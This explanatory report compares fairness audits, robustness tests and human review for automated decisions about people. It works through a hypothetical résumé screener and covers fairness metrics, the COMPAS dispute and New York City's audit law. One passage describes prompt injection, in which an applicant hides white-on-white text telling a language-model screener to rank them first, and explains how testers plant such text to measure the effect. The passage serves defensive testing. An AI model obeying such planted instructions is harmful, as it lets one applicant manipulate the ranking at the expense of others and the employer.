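# Fairness audits, adversarial robustness testing and human review as combined safeguards for automated decisions

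## What are the three safeguards, and which failures is each meant to catch?

Fairness audits, robustness tests and human review are three safeguards for automated decisions about people, such as who gets a job interview, a loan, a medical referral or a welfare payment. In a fairness audit, an auditor measures whether outcomes or errors differ between groups. In a robustness test, a tester tries to change a system's output by altering its input within stated limits. In human review, a person examines individual outputs and has the power to change the decision. Organisations often hear that they need all three, on the reasoning that one check catches failures another misses.

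The three safeguards protect a decision system, which consists of the data, model, threshold, staff and procedure that together produce a decision. A fault can occur in any of these parts. For example, a good model helps little if a manager sets the threshold carelessly or the staff never open the files.

### A résumé screener

A hypothetical employer receives 11,000 applications. A model gives each résumé a score that estimates how well the applicant would do in the job, and the employer interviews everyone who scores at or above a chosen threshold. Of these applicants, 10,000 state which of two groups they belong to. The system selects 1,200 of the 6,000 applicants in Group A and 600 of the 4,000 in Group B. The selection rate, the share of a group that gets the favourable decision, is therefore 20% for Group A and 15% for Group B. The other 1,000 applicants also get scores, but they can't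 be included in a comparison of the groups because they didn't state which one they belong to.

The model learned to score applicants from training data, here the records of past applicants and what happened to them. Its errors are either false positives, applicants who get an interview but would do the job badly, or false negatives, applicants who are rejected but would have done it well. Raising the threshold generally reduces false positives and increases false negatives. The employer can discover some false positives because it hires a few of them, but it almost never discovers false negatives because it doesn't see rejected applicants do the job.

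"Positive" only means that the model has flagged someone, and in other settings being flagged can harm that person. In fraud detection, a false positive is an innocent claimant suspected of fraud. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) reports that Michigan's MIDAS system falsely flagged over 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. One of the people it flagged, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

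A model can also go wrong when the people it scores differ from the people it learned from. Next year's applicants may hold new qualifications, or write their résumés with a chatbot. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem arising between places. The Public Safety Assessment, a tool that US courts use when deciding whether to detain defendants before trial, draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some places that use it, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in those cases. A score that indicated high risk in the original data indicates much less risk there, so courts detain too many people.

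### What each safeguard examines

A fairness audit looks for patterns across many decisions, such as the gap between group A's 20% rate and group B's 15%, which no single rejection can reveal. Outside auditors often have black-box access, meaning they can submit cases and see the decisions but cannot look inside the model. Their test cases then have to resemble the people the system serves. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out that the audit can otherwise overstate or understate the disparity. Auditors can work before launch, on historical or test cases, and again at intervals as real decisions accumulate. A bad result can lead the employer to move the threshold, retrain the model, look for the cause or withdraw the system. In the screener example, group B's rate is 0.75 of group A's, low enough to prompt a closer look under the US rule of thumb described below.

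A robustness test starts from a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. The most likely attacker here is an applicant who wants an interview, suspects that software reads the résumés, and can change every word of their own résumé but nothing in the model. If the screener uses a language model, the applicant might add an instruction to rank them first, in white text on a white background. Placing text in a document to influence the language model that reads it is called prompt injection. The tester plants such text in a sample of résumés that fell below the threshold and counts how many now clear it, which requires no information about groups. Most testing happens before launch and after major changes, and a bad result can delay the launch or lead engineers to strip out hidden text.

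In human review, a person examines a single case, either while the decision is still open or when someone challenges it. A recruiter, for example, may read every file, or only those that the system sends to a person instead of deciding automatically, which is called deferral. If the recruiter departs from the system's recommendation, that is an override. Review is supposed to prevent the kind of harm that Wang and colleagues recount, in which a Dutch algorithm for detecting welfare fraud, in use from 2013, wrongly accused 30,000 parents. In many cases the data about the family were incorrect, and the parents had no recourse.

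"Human oversight" is a broader term than "human review", though people often confuse them. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting an AI-written report on one patient, from systemic oversight, in which people study the system's behaviour over days or weeks and redesign or retrain it. They add a compliance layer, whose staff enforce regulations and contracts. Monitoring fairness between groups is part of systemic oversight, which uses aggregate data, so a fairness audit is a form of human oversight but not of human review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction: a person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop watches and steps in on exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. In-the-loop control is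 the strongest and slowest of the three, and reviewers start to rubber-stamp decisions when the caseload is heavy. A person over the loop can handle a large volume of decisions but sees harm to an individual late.

### Which failures fall to which safeguard

Raji and colleagues sorted 283 reported failures of AI and data-driven systems from 2012 to 2021 into ten kinds. One is deliberate attack. The others include tasks that no model could do, design mistakes, missing safety features and sellers' false claims. The table lists the main failures that could affect the screener. A "yes" means that a safeguard is meant to catch that failure, whether or not it does in practice.

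| Failure | Example in the résumé screener | Fairness audit | Robustness test | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rates differ between groups | 20% of group A go through, 15% of group B | Yes | No | No |
| Errors fall more heavily on one group | The system rejects good applicants from B more often | Yes | No | No |
| Someone manipulates the input | Hidden text tells the model to rank the applicant first | No | Yes | Partly |
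| A trivial change flips the decision | The same résumé scores lower in another file format | No | Yes | No |
| One person's data are wrong | The software misreads a date and finds a gap in employment | No | No | Yes |
| A case is unlike the training data | The applicant comes from a rare career path | No | No | Yes |
| The population changes after launch | A new qualification replaces the one the model learned | Partly | No | Partly |
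| The model predicts the wrong outcome | It predicts whom past managers liked | No | No | No |
| The system does not work for anybody | Scores are unrelated to job performance | No | No | No |
| The purpose is unlawful | The employer screens out likely union members | No | No | No |

Human review is rated "partly" for malicious manipulation because, although Gaube and colleagues count spotting it among an overseer's tasks, a recruiter who reads the printed page cannot see white text on it. Audits and human review are also rated "partly" for a change in the applicant pool. A repeated audit will detect the change only if it widens the gap between the groups, and a recruiter may notice that the recommendations have become odd but not be able to tell why.

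The bottom three rows are where I would expect an organisation with all three safeguards to feel safer than it is.

Algorithms often predict the wrong outcome because the right one is hard to measure. Employers want to know who would succeed if hired, but they have records of whom they hired before. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, gives the example of Amazon's recruiting algorithm, which penalised applications from women's colleges. In another example, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions wanted to find fraudulent claims but used inaccurate claims as a proxy, which grouped honest mistakes with fraud. An audit may detect a symptom, such as a gap between groups, but Coston notes that an algorithm can meet group fairness criteria and still predict the wrong outcome. An auditor who measures errors against the same flawed records will count predictions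 that repeat the prejudice in those records as correct.

Coston proposes a separate test for this fault. The evaluator picks one or more acceptable stand-ins for the real goal (for the screener, perhaps a supervisor's rating and staying in the job for a year) and one thing that the model must not be predicting, such as gender. After adjusting the scores separately to fit each outcome, the evaluator computes the average loss, a penalty for the distance between prediction and fact. The model passes if the loss for gender is reliably larger than the loss for every acceptable stand-in:

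E[loss for gender] > E[loss for stand-in j], for every j.

If the model predicts gender as well as it predicts job ratings, there is reason to doubt that it measures job performance. In Coston's trial on admissions, the test showed that the model predicted its intended outcome better than it predicted gender, but did not show this for race. Failing the test does not prove a model invalid, because the test can miss a real difference.

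A system that does not work at all can pass all three safeguards even more easily. If the screener picked names at random, groups A and B would have nearly equal selection rates, and hidden text could not move anyone up the list. A recruiter would find some of the choices strange, but each would look like an ordinary error. Raji and colleagues observe that audits of hiring tools focus on selection rates and rarely mention whether anyone has validated the product. Real systems are seldom as bad as random selection, but some are closer to it than their sellers claim. The health software company Epic put the accuracy of its sepsis predictor between 0.76 and 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Wang and colleagues cite a 2021 study that measured 0.63, after hundreds of US hospitals had adopted the tool.

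A screener built to keep out union members could have an unlawful purpose and still be accurate, even-handed between groups A and B, and hard to fool. Somebody has to ask whether the system should exist, and none of the three checks requires anyone to do so.

### Where the three practices came from

Fairness auditing grew out of employment-discrimination law. The law's central idea, according to the Federal Register (1978), is that a practice with an adverse impact on any race, sex or ethnic group is illegal unless business necessity justifies it. Research on unfair tests and hiring grew quickly after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, and *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that scholars soon found that some definitions of fairness were incompatible.

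The four-fifths rule flags possible cases of this kind when the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, falls below 0.8. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace the rule to California guidance of 1972. By one participant's account, the figure was a compromise between people who wanted 70% and others who wanted 90%, and it spared enforcement staff from statistical tests they had no means to run. Federal agencies adopted the rule in 1978 and said that it was "not intended as a legal definition". The agency that enforces US employment-discrimination law has since proposed withdrawing decades-old hiring guidelines, and the proposal has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

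Robustness testing comes from computer security, where system owners pay people to break into their systems before attackers do. Threat models also come from that field, as do adaptive attacks, in which the tester knows the defence and designs around it. These methods spread to machine learning through spam filtering, because senders began misspelling words to avoid detection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers have made general-purpose AI more resistant to attempts to bypass its safeguards, but that attackers still succeed at a high rate.

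Human review draws on research in human factors, the study of how people work with machines in places such as cockpits and nuclear plants. Researchers in that field were never very optimistic about people's ability to monitor machines. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites work from 1999 in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. Researchers call this tendency automation bias.

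### Layers and holes

The case for combining the three rests on defence in depth, an older idea from nuclear engineering in which several barriers are built so that the system stays safe if any one of them fails. Its best-known image is the Swiss cheese model. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) dates the first version to 1987, when the nuclear engineer John Wreathall sketched overlapping planes and the psychologist James Reason added holes to them. Rob Lee suggested the cheese metaphor in the early 1990s.

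Reason (2000) made the image famous in *Human error*, which pictures each defence as a slice whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. Harm gets through when the holes in many slices briefly line up. Some holes come from active failures, which are slips and violations by the people doing the work. Others come from latent conditions, which are decisions by designers and managers that may cause no harm for years. For the screener, clicking "approve" without reading the file is an active failure by the recruiter. The staffing plan that gives the recruiter a minute per file is a latent condition, and retraining the recruiter will not fix it.

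The Swiss cheese model fits automated decisions imperfectly. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* observes that the model emphasises chance over deliberate action, whereas an applicant who uses hidden text is deliberately trying to get past the safeguards. The safeguards also do not all address the same failures. Most failures in the table have a single "yes", so only one safeguard covers them, and none covers the last three.

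Where two safeguards do cover the same failure, the second adds little if it misses the same cases as the first. Dung and Mai (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that combining methods for keeping advanced AI safe gives no extra protection if they all fail under exactly the same conditions. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), on AI that models its surroundings, calls for safeguards that rely on partly independent observations, models and authority. The screener's safeguards could easily lack that independence. If the auditor measures errors against the employer's past hires, and the recruiter learned what a good applicant looks like from those same hires, a bias in them would make both checks miss the same faults. This is a correlated failure, in which several checks miss the same faults more often than chance would predict.

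## How does a fairness audit measure unequal outcomes?

A fairness auditor first has to choose a decision to study, the groups to compare, the data, a measure and a threshold for concern. The auditor then estimates how much of any gap could be due to chance. The same system can pass or fail depending on these choices, and the longest-running arguments about fairness audits mostly concern the choice of measure.

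For the résumé screener, the auditor could study the scores, the interviews or the eventual job offers. Interviews are a sensible choice because the model and its threshold determine who gets one, whereas managers also influence the offers. The auditor then compares the decisions for groups A and B, using the 10,000 applicants who stated a group. Excluding the other 1,000 can distort the result.

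### Selection rates and chance

The simplest measure is selection-rate parity, also called statistical or demographic parity, which requires the system to select the same share of each group. The screener's rates are 0.20 for group A and 0.15 for group B, so its impact ratio is 0.75, below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

Some tools score applicants and leave the selection to the employer. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains that under New York City's audit law, auditors of these tools compare the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can mislead when the employer's threshold is far from the median. With the screener, only the top 18% of applicants get interviews, and two groups could have the same share of their members in the top half but different shares in the top 18%.

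To see whether chance could explain the gap, the auditor divides it by its standard error, the typical size of the gap that luck alone would produce:

z = (r_A − r_B) / √[ r(1 − r)(1/n_A + 1/n_B) ]

Here r_A and r_B are the two groups' selection rates, n_A and n_B are the group sizes (6,000 and 4,000), and r is the overall selection rate, 0.18. The standard error is 0.0078, so z is 0.05 / 0.0078, or about 6.4. Auditors conventionally treat a difference as statistically significant when z is above 1.96 or below -1.96, which happens by chance about 5% of the time. A z of 6.4 would occur by chance in fewer than one in a billion audits.

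A small employer might use the same screener on 60 applicants from group A and 40 from group B, and interview 12 from A and 6 from B. The rates are still 0.20 and 0.15 and the impact ratio is still 0.75, but the standard error is ten times larger and z is only about 0.64. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time. If the employer had interviewed one more person from group B, the impact ratio would have been 0.875 and the screener would have passed the four-fifths rule.

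A small audit that finds no gap is weak evidence of fairness because it has little statistical power, meaning it is unlikely to detect a gap that exists. With 100 applicants, an auditor would detect a true difference between rates of 20% and 15% only about 9% of the time. Reaching the usual target of 80% power would take about 1,900 applicants, split 60 to 40 between the groups.

Large audits have the opposite problem, since even small gaps become statistically significant. With 10,000 applicants, rates of 20% and 18% give a z of about 2.5, yet the impact ratio is 0.9, above the usual 0.8 threshold. Reporting the gap with a confidence interval is more useful. The 95% interval runs from 3.5 to 6.5 percentage points for the large employer, and from 10 points in group B's favour to 20 points in group A's for the small one.

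### Measures that take account of outcomes

Selection rates don't measure whether the right people were selected. If a larger share of applicants from group A than from group B hold a licence that the job requires, a perfectly accurate screener would select the groups at different rates. Other measures therefore compare the decisions with what happened afterwards, or with what would have happened if the decision had been different.

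| Measure | What it requires | In the résumé screener |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate parity | Equal probability of selection | The employer interviews the same share of A and B |
| Equal false negative rates | Equal probability of rejection among people who would do well | Good applicants from A and B face the same risk of rejection |
| Equal false positive rates | Equal probability of selection among people who would do badly | Weak applicants from A and B have the same chance of an interview |
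| Predictive parity | Equal probability of doing well among people selected | The same share of interviewees from A and B would do the job well |
| Calibration within groups | Among people with score s, a share s of each group does well | Of applicants who score 0.7, 70% of A and 70% of B would do well |
| Counterfactual test | The same decision when only the group or a signal of it changes | The same résumé gets the same result under another name |

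Equal opportunity means equal false negative rates across groups. Equalized odds, also called error rate balance, requires equal false positive rates as well. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) notes that equally qualified people can be treated differently even when acceptance rates are equal, and that treating qualified people equally can still leave groups with unequal burdens of false positives.

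Scores can be calibrated in two groups but still fail predictive parity. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains that this happens when scores above the threshold are distributed differently in the two groups. Suppose the threshold for an interview is 0.5, and the selected applicants from group A all score 0.9 while those from group B all score 0.6. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, 90% of the applicants selected from A would do well, compared with 60% of those selected from B.

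### Why the measures conflict

An employer usually cannot satisfy every row of the table at once when the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of people who would do well.

Suppose the screener assesses 1,000 applicants from each group, and 30% of those in A and 20% of those in B would do well (the base rates). In both groups, it rejects 40% of the applicants who would do well, a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.4. Of the applicants it selects in each group, 60% would do well, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.6.

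In group A, 300 people would do well, and the screener selects 180 of them. Those 180 make up 60% of everyone selected from A, so the screener selects 300 people in total, including 120 who would do badly. Its false positive rate (FPR) is 120 out of the 700 who would do badly, or 17.1%. In group B, 200 people would do well, and the screener selects 120 of them, along with 80 people who would do badly. Its FPR for group B is 80 out of the 800 who would do badly, or 10.0%.

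Chouldechova gives the general formula, in which p is the base rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The share of a group that the system selects correctly is p(1 − FNR). Multiplying by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the share selected by mistake, and dividing that by 1 − p gives the false positive rate, which is the proportion selected among people who would do badly. If PPV and FNR are the same for both groups, the false positive rate depends only on p, so it must differ between groups with different values of p. An engineer could lower group A's false positive rate to 10% while keeping its false negative rate at 40%, but then 72% of A's interviewees would do well, compared with 60% of B's.

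That formula concerns predictive parity. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for calibration. Their version of equal error rates requires both groups to have the same average score, y, among people who would do well and the same average score, x, among people who would do badly. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score must equal its base rate, p, so p = py + (1 − p)x. Rearranging gives p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y). Since x and y are the same for both groups, their base rates must be equal too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x is 0 and y is 1, so x/(1 − y) is undefined.

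Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a system can come close to meeting all the fairness conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. The result applies to scores from any source, including a panel of human recruiters.

### The COMPAS dispute

These proofs came out of an argument about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending. The figures for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants were as follows.

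| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share arrested again | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: scored above 4, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: scored 4 or below, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value: arrested again, among those scored above 4 | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the error rates that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high score was about equally predictive for both races, and other researchers found the scores well calibrated by race. Both sides' calculations were broadly correct.

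Chouldechova showed that with base rates of 51% and 39%, a tool with predictive parity was bound to have unequal error rates. Raising the cutoff from 4 to 7, as some critics of ProPublica proposed, left a large imbalance. By her formula, if COMPAS had had its overall PPV of 61% and its overall false negative rate of 37% in both groups, the difference in base rates alone would still have led to false positive rates of about 42% and 26%, a gap roughly three quarters as large as the one ProPublica found.

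According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica's two-year dataset mistakenly included too many reoffenders, making the overall reoffending rate 45.1% instead of 36.2%. Correcting the error changes the predictive values but barely affects the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

### Which measure should govern?

The principle of treating like cases alike does not determine which measure of fairness an audit should use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* explains that "alike" could mean having the same score, which favours calibration, or going on to behave in the same way, which favours equal error rates.

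Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue against using either as a target. They would instead estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everybody. Equalising error rates usually means using different thresholds, so a court might detain a defendant from one group and release a riskier one from another. Accurate estimates can require using group membership. Women are less likely to reoffend than men with similar records, so a gender-neutral score overstates women's risk. Wisconsin uses separate tools for this reason.

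Corbett-Davies and Goel do not think calibration is enough either. A bank that wants to avoid lending to a minority could score applicants by neighbourhood alone and ignore their income and credit history. If the groups within each neighbourhood default at about the same rate, the scores are calibrated, but the bank still turns away creditworthy people who live in neighbourhoods with high default rates. An auditor therefore has to check what information the model leaves out.

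Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that at most one of eleven proposed measures, calibration within groups, is necessary for fairness. The argument uses coin flips. Suppose each person holds a coin, and the algorithm knows exactly how often each coin lands heads. In one room, half the coins land heads 90% of the time and half 10%. In another room, the figures are 60% and 40%. The best possible algorithm predicts heads for every coin that lands heads more than half the time. Its false positive rate is 10% in the first room and 40% in the second, though the base rate is 50% in both. The rates differ only because the second room's coins are harder to predict, so it would be odd to call the algorithm unfair to the people in that room.

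Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues against Hedden that calibration by race doesn't guarantee that a score means the same thing whoever receives it. Real people, unlike those in philosophy examples, belong to many groups at once. Scores calibrated by race may be badly calibrated by sex or age, and only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group. COMPAS scores, for example, were roughly calibrated by race, but ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men with that rating.

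Other writers defend error rates as evidence of how much care an institution takes over each group. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups and treats a difference as a reason to suspect unfairness, but does not say that it is unfair in itself. By ProPublica's counts, COMPAS made about 1.5 false positives for every false negative among Black defendants and about 0.8 among white defendants, so its errors were more often too severe for Black defendants and too lenient for white defendants.

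Asking the people affected by a decision does not produce agreement that error rates should be equal across groups. In *I think this is fair* (2025), 26 participants chose fairness measures for different personal characteristics in an exercise on credit decisions. Only 10 of their 128 choices were for equalized odds, which requires equal error rates across groups. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) treats the choice of measure as also depending on the law and the interests at stake.

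The best basis for choosing a measure is probably the harm each kind of error does. In hiring, the false negative rate comes closest to measuring what a rejected applicant would complain of, being qualified but turned away. In fraud detection or pretrial detention, the false positive rate is more relevant because false positives harm innocent people. An employer should pick the measure before seeing the results, since there are so many that one will usually give a favorable result.

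### Paired tests

Paired tests don't require knowing who would have done the job well. The tester makes two copies of a résumé, gives one a name that suggests a white applicant and the other a name that suggests a Black applicant, and compares the results. Economists have long sent such pairs to human employers. With a language model, a tester can submit thousands of copies in a day.

A paired test is narrower than counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person would have received the same decision if they had belonged to another group all their life. They might then have gone to a different school or started in a different job, so the auditor needs a theory of what group membership causes. A paired test that changes only the name on a résumé would not have exposed Amazon's recruiting algorithm, which penalised applications from women's colleges, because both copies would have listed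 the same college. Counterfactual fairness can conflict with the other measures. *Yet another impossibility theorem in algorithmic fairness* (2023) describes realistic circumstances in which satisfying it means violating both equalized odds and predictive parity.

Some paired tests of language models have found favouritism towards women and minorities, while others have found penalties against them. One possible explanation is the form of the question. An earlier 2026 study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side.

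Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage, and fixed their main test before collecting any data. They took 12 profiles in each field, put 40 names on each one, and sent five language models 40,726 requests in total. The models rated a profile from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four candidates. The reversal did not appear. Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons between groups, and none was statistically significant after they corrected for making so many. (Without a correction, 36 comparisons would produce about two false alarms on average.)

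The order of the candidates mattered at least as much as their names. Being listed first raised a candidate's ranking by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest group effect was 0.049. The estimates are too uncertain to show that order matters more, but an auditor who always listed the same group first could easily have reported an order effect as a racial one.

Vohra and Ravikiran also measured how small a bias they could have detected, which few auditors do. They planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them. It recovered 0.48 of a planted 0.50 standard deviations, but could not distinguish a planted 0.10 from zero. Their null result is strongest for hiring, where extra data let them rule out a ranking penalty against Black candidates as large as the biggest one in the aid study. They could not rule out a penalty of that size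 for lending or triage.

Comparing candidates who are identical except for their names may not reveal whether a model is biased. When four candidates differed only in having names associated with different races, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked about the request, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. They also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties do not prove that the models were hiding a preference. To get a usable answer, the auditor has to include candidates of different quality, but the names may then be unevenly matched to quality. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's side experiments, candidates with Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower, but those names happened to be on weaker résumés. Comparing résumés of similar quality reduced the gap to 0.01.

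Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four other models on 210 résumés and found a strong order effect in the opposite direction. All four picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, and two picked it less than half the time when it came first. Changing surnames to ones associated with India's disadvantaged castes and tribes made no statistically significant difference overall.

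The answer format affected what Roy and colleagues could detect. When they removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, one model's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted every version. An auditor who recorded only the shortlisting decisions would have missed the drop, and could miss a penalty for a candidate's name in the same way. An audit should therefore use the same answer format as the employer and present every set of candidates in several orders.

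### Combinations of groups

An audit that compares races and sexes separately can miss a disparity that affects a combination of the two. Suppose the screener selects 20% of men and 10% of women in racial group A, and 10% of men and 20% of women in racial group B, and that all four subgroups are the same size. Both racial groups have a selection rate of 15%, and so do both sexes. The impact ratio is 1 in each comparison, even though half the applicants are half as likely as the others to get an interview.

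Roy and colleagues cite a large 2025 experiment in which several language models scored candidates with comparable qualifications. The models gave higher scores to candidates with names associated with women and lower scores to those with names associated with Black men. An audit by race alone would average the results for Black men and Black women, and might find little difference between racial groups.

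Auditors can't reliably check every combination because the subgroups soon become too small. For a subgroup of 100 people with a selection rate of 15%, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, which is wider than the gap between groups A and B. Checking more combinations also produces more false alarms. Auditors usually have to decide in advance which combinations matter most, and report how large a gap they could have missed in each.

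### Biased labels and missing outcomes

Measures that use outcomes depend on the label, the record of what happened to each person, so any prejudice in the label affects them too. The base rates of 30% and 20% in the earlier example might reflect real differences in performance, or they might come from managers who gave employees from group B worse ratings for the same work. An auditor who has only those ratings can't tell which.

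The best-known case is an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, which Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019. It predicted each patient's medical costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so at the same score Black patients were sicker. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both races, so an auditor who checked only its calibration against costs would have missed the bias. The researchers found it by comparing the scores with measures of health. They estimated that removing it would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

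COMPAS has a similar weakness, because ProPublica and Northpointe both defined reoffending as a new arrest. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that Black and white Americans who commit the same offence are often arrested at different rates, especially for minor drug crimes. Some of the difference between the 51% and 39% base rates may therefore come from policing. Predicting arrests for violent crime reduces the problem, since researchers believe those records are less distorted. However, better labels are not always available.

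Sometimes an audit has no label for the true outcome. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) points out that measuring equal opportunity and calibration requires the true outcome for everyone, including people the system turned down. A bank never learns whether a rejected borrower would have repaid, and the employer using the screener likewise cannot directly calculate a false negative rate.

The employer could estimate how many good applicants it rejected by giving a work test to a random sample of them. Suppose it tests 200 of the 3,400 people it rejected from group B, and 20 of them do well. That suggests it rejected about 340 good applicants from the group, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 200 to 480. If 360 of the 600 it selected from group B would also do well, the group's false negative rate is about 49%, with a range of 36% to 57%. Testing 200 rejected applicants from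 each group would reveal a large difference in false negative rates but could easily miss a moderate one.

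## What do fairness audits miss in practice?

According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), New York City was the first place to require fairness audits of commercial hiring software. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, forbids employers to use an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results on their websites and give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool.

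The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and wrote the detailed rules. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the auditor to calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, which makes 23 groups in the rule's worked examples. The auditor may skip the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

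Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio that a tool must meet. In one worked example, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit", and the impact ratio is 0.33 for Asian women and 0.47 for white men. Under this law, the employer could post those figures and keep using the tool. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) confirms that the law requires no particular action after a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

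Auditors also don't have to check for bias based on disability, age or pregnancy. Gerchick and colleagues cite research that traces these gaps partly to industry lobbying. Leaving out age matters because the first US settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, in 2023, involved software that automatically rejected older applicants. An auditor who calculated only what Local Law 144 requires would not have checked for that. The law also doesn't require any measure of errors, so a tool could reject good applicants from one group far more often without affecting the required figures.

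### Who has to publish an audit

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. DCWP defines this to mean that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

The law covers the résumé screener because everyone at or above the threshold gets an interview and nobody else does. If a recruiter instead gave 30% of the weight to the score, 35% to experience and 35% to a writing sample, the law would no longer apply, even though the same model would be scoring the same applicants. Outsiders can't see whether the recruiter uses those weights or just follows the score. Software that searches a résumé bank or invites people to apply is also exempt because those people haven't yet applied for a specific job, so a tool that rarely invites anyone from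 group B would need no audit.

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for compliance. They found 18 employers with audit reports and 13 with notices to applicants. The 95% without audit reports were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not use such tools, or may have decided that theirs fall outside the definition. Others may have been waiting for an auditor, or had an audit done and kept the results private. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which researchers can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the rest should have complied.

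Withholding an audit with bad results may also be cheaper than publishing it. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which Wright and colleagues put at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. A published audit that shows a disparity could help federal regulators or rejected applicants bring a much larger discrimination case. If employers with bad results tend not to publish them, the published audits will overstate how fair the tools in use are. The reports that the students found had mostly good results, with 96% of their 386 impact ratios above 0.8.

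### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected every Local Law 144 audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits, each covering a particular tool for a particular position. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had audits they could find.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This can be consistent with the students' 96% figure because one audit can contain 23 ratios. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 61% of audits of that size would have at least one low ratio. Some of the low ratios are probably due to chance in small groups.

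All the low ratios appeared in comparisons by race or by combinations of race and sex, and none in comparisons of men with women overall. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants had a rate less than four-fifths that of a group of white applicants. The rest showed no clear pattern.

Many reports also contained basic mistakes or omissions. In 54% of audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which can't happen if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate as the rule requires. Some reports gave selection rates that didn't match the numbers in the same table. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find the date the tool was first used in 86% of audits, although the law requires it, and couldn't find which job the tool was used to fill in 62%. Of the 25 reports they found from 2023, only 13 were followed by another in 2024, and some of the later reports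 appeared to reuse data from the same period as the 2023 ones.

### Applicants of unknown group

The most common problem was missing information about applicants. In 83% of audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some of the people the tool had assessed, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. DCWP does not allow auditors to infer race or sex, so they leave these applicants out of the calculations and report how many there were.

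To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rates a group could have. Let n be the number of known applicants from the group, s the number of those whom the tool selected, and x the number of applicants whose group is unknown. If all the unknown applicants belong to this group, its selection rate lies within these bounds:

s/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x)

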